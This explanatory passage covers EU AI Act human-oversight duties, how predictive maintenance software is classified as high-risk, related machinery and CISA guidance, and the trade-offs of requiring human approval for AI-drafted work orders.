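The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
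- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A planner who is allowed to reject a draft work order but has no time to read it arguably lacks that support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm outputs only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must confirm a match. A company that requires a planner to confirm every work order is usually making its own choice.

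The duty on automation bias is also modest. Providers have to help people stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not help much. In Knocton and colleagues' study, participants were no more accurate when they knew how often their aid gave false alarms. Showing people evidence independent of the model, or limiting the number of draft work orders, would probably help more.

### When a maintenance system is high-risk

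Most predictive maintenance software probably falls outside the high-risk category, because its purpose is to save money and avoid stoppages. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the classification depends mainly on whether the software is a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property.

A safety component is high-risk if it is used in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other critical services. The coal plant's twin probably would not qualify, because it helped to avoid an unplanned outage, but a model that a gas company relied on to shut down a compressor before it ruptured probably would. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that, for regulated products, a system can be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just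 by describing its product as advisory.

A safety component of a machine is high-risk if EU product law also requires an outside body to assess it. Aircraft and trains come under separate legislation, so Article 14 would not directly govern systems like those in the helicopter and East Palestine accidents, even in Europe.

Software that issues automatic work orders can also count as high-risk under the Act's rules on employment. These rules cover software that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors their performance. A program that gives difficult jobs to technicians it has rated as fast might therefore be covered, while one that sends each job to whoever is free is unlikely to be.

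The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to National Law Review, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new dates, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, appear here with the date for the EU's new machinery law.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and employment | 2 December 2027 |
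| AI Act: high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Paul Weiss and National Law Review both list machinery among the products with the 2028 date. The amendment changed more than the timetable, so manufacturers should check the amended classification rules.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave excessive demands on high-risk systems. The burden on maintenance software may be light, since most of it is not high-risk, but a vendor still has to work out whether its product is high-risk.

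### Machinery and industrial control

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006 and applies mainly to manufacturers. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This rule could cover a model that stops a press when someone reaches into it, but normally not one that predicts wear in the press's bearings, because that model has no safety function.

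Under the regulation, a company that modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, including through software, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection. Allowing a maintenance model to override a machine's safety stop could have this result, but connecting the model to a read-only data feed is unlikely to.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises plant owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, make clear who is responsible for it, and keep human oversight and a way to continue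 safely if the AI fails. It also warns against using language models to make safety decisions and letting operators lose the skills they need to work without AI.

An assistant that drafts work orders can fit this advice fairly easily. It needs to read sensor data and write to the maintenance database, but it doesn't need to open valves. If it has no connection for sending commands, a wrong draft cannot move any equipment until a person acts on it.

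### Should every work order need approval?

The best argument for mandatory approval is that workers have information the software lacks, such as a colleague's remark or a recent change in how a machine is running. Approval lets people use this information before a crew opens a healthy machine. It also limits the damage if a new software version starts making the same mistake on every pump.

Mandatory approval also makes someone responsible for questioning the work orders. Without it, the vendor may assume that the plant is checking the orders, while the plant assumes that the vendor has tested them.

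The opposing argument is that a signature can transfer blame without reducing risk. At East Palestine, the rules would have let the train continue even if the analyst had seen the alert. Requiring him to click "approve" would not have stopped the train, but would have left a record that he had agreed. Similarly, a manager who gives a planner 60 drafts an hour to approve leaves a minute for each, but can still point to the planner's name on a bad work order.

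Requiring approval can also cause harmful delays. Lam and colleagues warn that relying too much on automation makes people less aware of what is happening, but that too much manual intervention slows the response. An approval rule makes the plant less safe if it leaves an urgent inspection waiting behind 40 routine lubrication jobs.

There is a strong case for requiring human approval of jobs that are expensive, hard to reverse or dangerous, provided that the planner has time to check them. The case is weak for cheap, harmless jobs, where checking an occasional sample would find recurring mistakes with much less work. Urgent safety actions need a different rule, because a machine may have to stop within seconds, before anyone could approve it.

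Companies could assign blame more fairly by recording more than a name and a time with each approval. The record could include how many draft work orders the planner handled that hour, what evidence the screen showed and whether the planner had the authority to refuse. If an approved job later injured someone, investigators could then tell whether the planner had been careless or had never had a realistic chance to find the mistake.
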